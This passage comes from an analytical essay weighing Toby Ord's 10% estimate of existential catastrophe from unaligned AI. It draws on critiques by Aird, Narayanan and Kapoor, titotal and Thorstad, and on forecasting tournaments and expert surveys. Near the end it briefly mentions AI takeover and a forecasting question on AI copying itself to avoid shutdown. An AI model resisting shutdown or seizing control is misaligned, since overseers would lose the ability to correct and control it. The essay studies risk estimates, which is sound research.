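| Current methods safer: 15%, others 30% | 19.5% | 13.5% | 23.1% | 25.5% |
| Current methods riskier: 25%, others 10% | 16.5% | 6.5% | 9.7% | 10.5% |

If both routes are equally dangerous and other methods eventually recover all the lost probability, the stall only delays the risk. If they recover none of it, the total falls to 10%.

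Ord's forecast gives a rough idea of which is more likely. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2038 at 50% and by 2126 at 90%. If it has not arrived by 2038, this implies an 80% chance (40 of the remaining 50 points) that it arrives by 2126. This is only a rough value for s, because some of those later arrivals would still use today's methods, but Ord evidently does not expect the failure of one approach to prevent transformative AI. With s at 80% and equal conditional risks, a stall would lower the total only from 18% to 16.4%.

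The rest depends on whether the other methods would be safer. Today's models know about human values and reason in a readable way. Nobody planned these two great advantages, and a new kind of AI might lack both. Ord noted in July that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was only about nine years old, and that its successor in 2035 could have quite different properties. If the new systems learned mainly by trial and error, as AlphaZero did, much of his 2020 argument would apply to them again. In the table's second case, a stall makes the century more dangerous if other methods recover more than half of the lost probability.

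The third case is more hopeful because it assumes that people would use the delay well. They might agree on a treaty, or choose a new method because it was easier to control. Ord also thinks that the longer AI takes, the more likely governments are to lead its development instead of companies. This could reduce the commercial pressure to hurry, though governments could race each other instead.

Ord's estimate also depends on the length of the period it covers. If a stall delayed transformative AI from 2110 to 2130, his estimate for the century would fall because the danger would come after that period, but the people alive in 2130 would still face it.

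## Whether such an estimate is reliable to within a factor of three

The factor of three that Ord allowed in his table's caption gives a range for AI from about 3% to 30%.

Aird's first reaction in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* was that a factor of three sounded "remarkably un-uncertain" for this subject. He allowed that ten years of work might be enough to determine the order of magnitude, but suspected that even this would remain in doubt. He also pointed out that a large estimate has more room to be too high than too low. The real risk from AI cannot be a hundred times Ord's figure, because that would be 1,000%, but it could be a hundred times smaller.

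A reader replied that, since these are personal probabilities, the caption describes how much Ord thinks new information could change his estimates. The reader added that one can check probabilities against events only in large sets, by seeing whether the things someone calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and that no such set exists for existential catastrophes.

If the reply is right, Ord should expect his estimate to fall more often than it rises. People who expect their future estimates to average something other than today's figure should change today's figure now. Suppose new information will move Ord either up to 30% or down to 3.3%. For the average to stay at 10%, the chance of the upward move has to be about 25%:

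0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 3.3% ≈ 10%

He would then be three times as likely to lower his estimate as to raise it, though any increase would be much larger. A modest decrease over a few years would not show that 10% had been a bad estimate.

### The case against using such numbers in policy

The reply makes the caption easier to defend, but a description of one philosopher's state of mind is a weak basis for a law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government must justify restrictions on freedom to the people it restricts, and that nobody can justify any particular probability of AI catastrophe.

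An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

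A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some estimate how much compute AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

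A forecaster with an excellent record might deserve some trust without giving reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI takeover, and they add a mathematical argument. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that the other was better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Forecasters could therefore exaggerate rare dangers enormously without damaging their scores.

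This mathematical argument is weaker against a figure as high as Ord's. Overall scores hide the error, but counting how many of the events happened can reveal it. If someone gave a 10% chance to each of 50 events whose real chance was 1 in 1,000, their forecast would imply about five occurrences, but there would probably be none. Nobody has 50 events comparable to an AI takeover, however, so the main problem is the lack of a reference class.

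Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high estimate can be a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts as research, and they think governments can use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. On existential risk, they recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader objected that if nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it would probably increase the danger, as they also claim. This is a good objection. Their argument is a strong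 reason not to base a law on the 10% figure, but it doesn't support a figure near zero.

Another reader noted that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which a single total does not show. This is particularly true of Ord's 10%, because he already allowed for the protective measures he expected.

### Whether 1% and 10% call for the same response

Ord defended his 10% estimate against an estimate of 2% by saying that little evidence separates the two and that both call for much the same action. He said the same about an estimate of 1 in 100 in *The Precipice*.

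His point about evidence is correct. A probability of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99, and 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9, so the odds differ by a factor of 11. Three independent observations would be enough to raise the probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 if each was a little over twice as likely in a world where AI is dangerous as in one where it isn't.

The point about priorities holds for measures that require little sacrifice, such as safety research, but not for those that require a lot. Suppose a long moratorium on advanced AI would halve the risk, and that people consider losing the benefits as bad as a 2% chance of catastrophe. The moratorium would be worthwhile if the risk is 10%, because it would remove five percentage points, but not if the risk is 1%, because it would remove only half a point.

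Ord's argument would do little to persuade Narayanan and Kapoor. They accept that a 1% risk of catastrophe would have drastic implications for policy, but deny that anyone has good grounds for the 1% figure. Ord's defence works against a critic who prefers 1 in 100, but not against one who prefers 1 in 100,000 or refuses to give a number.

### Why the highest estimate on a list is suspect

AI has the largest estimated risk in Ord's table, which is a reason to be wary of the figure. The highest of many uncertain estimates tend to be too high, because overestimating a risk can move it up the ranking. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse.

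Suppose ten dangers each carry a real risk of 1%. An assessor's estimate of each is equally likely to be three times too low, correct, or three times too high. For any one danger, an overestimate is no more likely than an underestimate. But the chance that the assessor overestimates at least one of the ten is:

1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.98

The top danger on the list will therefore nearly always show a risk of 3%, three times the truth.

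Larger errors make the effect much worse. The pseudonymous blogger titotal had argued in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that data on past harms are mostly unreliable as a guide to extinction. In June 2026, titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated an assessor who ranks such dangers. The simulation had three main assumptions:

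- The assessor considers 100 possible threats.
- Every threat has a real risk of at least 1 in 10 million, and larger risks are rarer. Only a tenth of the threats exceed 1 in a million, only a hundredth exceed 1 in 100,000, and so on.
- About two-thirds of the assessor's estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction.

In several thousand runs of titotal's model, the top-ranked threat typically appeared to have a risk of around 1%, when its true risk was about 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of 60,000. Dividing Ord's 10% by the 50,000 in titotal's title would give a risk of 1 in 500,000. Assuming a 50% chance of AGI, the risk conditional on AGI would be 1 in 250,000. titotal did not make this calculation, and warned that the model was too rough to justify any precise correction.

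A second simulation bears more directly on AI. titotal divided the threats into 50 that researchers can study fairly well, with typical errors of a factor of 10, and 50 speculative ones, with typical errors of a factor of 100. The top speculative threat usually looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. titotal concluded that if Ord considers his AI estimate much less certain than his nuclear war estimate, he could reasonably decide that nuclear war is the bigger risk.

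Several readers thought titotal had built the result into the assumptions. One of them, dan.pandori, noted that the real risks in the model covered about two orders of magnitude while the errors covered eight. titotal reran the model with a wider range of real risks and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100.

Another reader, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves almost no room for a threat that really is large. The arithmetic supports this. Under titotal's main assumptions, each of the 100 threats has a 1 in a million chance of posing a real risk above 10%, so the chance that any of them does is about 1 in 10,000. Anyone who starts from those odds will treat an estimate of 10% as a mistake almost regardless of the evidence. Jack_S also argued that many people had identified AI as a danger independently, often before anyone ranked it against other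 threats, and had since learned from watching the technology develop.

A less extreme starting point gives a smaller correction. Suppose, for illustration, that serious candidates for existential risk usually have real risks within a factor of 10 of 1 in 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected estimate is a weighted average of the assessor's own figure and that starting point:

log(corrected) = w × log(0.1) + (1 − w) × log(0.001)

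The weight w is s² ÷ (s² + e²), where s is the spread of the real risks and e is the typical error. Both are measured in powers of ten, so a factor of 10 counts as 1 and a factor of 3 as about 0.5.

| Typical error in the estimate | Weight on the estimate | What 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 0.8 | 4% |
| A factor of 10 | 0.5 | 1% |
| A factor of 100 | 0.2 | 0.25% |

If Ord's caption is right about the size of his errors, correcting for the curse might reduce his estimate by a little over half. If his errors are as large as titotal supposes, the correction would remove nearly all of it. Ord may already have made some of this correction, but his method makes that doubtful, because he started his estimate of the conditional risk somewhere between 5% and 95% rather than at the level of danger such threats usually turn out to pose.

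Even a large overestimate may not change which danger ranks first. As the reader MaxReith pointed out, if every estimate is equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate should still take priority. The ranking can change only when some estimates are much less certain than others, as they are with AI and nuclear war.

### How far Thorstad's criticism reaches

The philosopher David Thorstad is one of the best-known critics of high estimates of existential risk. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and argues that high estimates tend to weaken the case for reducing existential risk. This is his main argument about such estimates, and it does not show that Ord's AI figure is wrong.

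Thorstad argues that saving humanity from one catastrophe is worth less if another will probably follow soon. Humanity would last about six centuries on average with a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, but about 600 centuries with a risk of 1 in 600, so surviving this century would preserve far more in the second case. Ord can avoid this conclusion because he thinks the dangerous period will be short. The dispute is about later centuries, so someone could accept Thorstad's whole argument and still put the risk from AI this century at 10%.

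Thorstad has separately argued that existential risk today is much lower than many effective altruists believe, starting with Ord's treatment of climate change. In an interview, *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, he discusses an idea closer to AI, "regression to the inscrutable", which is the tendency for concern to settle on dangers that are hard to investigate. Ord's table fits this pattern, as Koehler had pointed out to him. However, a new technology might be both hard to investigate and very dangerous, so the pattern is a reason for suspicion but not a refutation.

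### How widely the estimates differ

Another way to test whether such an estimate is reliable to within a factor of three is to check whether well-informed people give estimates that close together. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions and tried to persuade each other. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even among the AI specialists, the middle half of answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

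The two groups had four months to discuss their reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much.

The tournament was not a fully independent check on Ord, because its organisers had shown participants his estimate along with several others. One participant suspected that many people took Ord's 10% as the alarmist position and did not want to go above it. Aird had worried in 2020 that readers would anchor on the table. Wording can matter even more for people who have not studied the subject. Members of the public gave a median estimate of existential risk of 5% under one version of the organisers' question and 1 in 15 million under another.

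In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen for their strong disagreement about AI. They spent eight weeks reading and talking. At the start, the median member of the concerned group gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

The groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically valuable mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the conditional risks are:

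Concerned group: 0.20 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

Sceptics: 0.0012 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

The concerned group's figure is close to Ord's 1 in 5, while the sceptics' is about 170 times lower. The two groups disagree almost entirely about the second factor, as do Fodor and Ord.

The two groups disagreed partly about speed. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, and their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The groups gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years.

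Two surveys from 2026 gave higher figures than the sceptics. In February, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, let the organisers publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such dangers, and one critic said the guest list favoured a particular set of views within the field. The question covered all causes, not only AI, so Ord's total of 1 in 6 is a better comparison than his 1 in 10.

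In May and June, the larger expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of a different outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
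|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | To about 2120 | 10% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | To 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | To 2100 | 0.12% |
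| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | To 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | To 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | To 2100 | 10% |

The estimates cover outcomes that differ too much for a simple average to be meaningful. The 2026 panel's definition includes a disaster that killed a billion people, even if civilisation recovered, but Ord's does not. An AI takeover that killed no one would meet only Ord's definition. The difference in time periods matters less, since most of the surveys' periods end only about 20 years before Ord's.

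Ord and the tournament defined the risk differently, which explains part of the gap between their estimates. One commenter on the 2023 study thought that extinction from AI was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. At that ratio, the specialists' 3% chance of extinction would correspond to about a 15% chance of an extremely bad outcome, well inside Ord's range of 3% to 30%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would correspond to about 2%, a little below that range. But definitions can't explain the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters, because both groups answered the same question.

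Informed people therefore disagree by much more than a factor of three, mainly at the low end of the estimates. That range might still describe how much Ord expected his own estimate to change.

### Whether past accuracy can settle it

One way to choose between the groups is to compare their accuracy so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

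This is limited evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the short-term questions, and individuals with better records did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. A forecaster could also be wrong about how fast AI improves but right about whether people can control it. The sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century and still put the risk near 1 in 1,000.

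They said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. One of the most informative questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is related evidence. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to the METR question would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.
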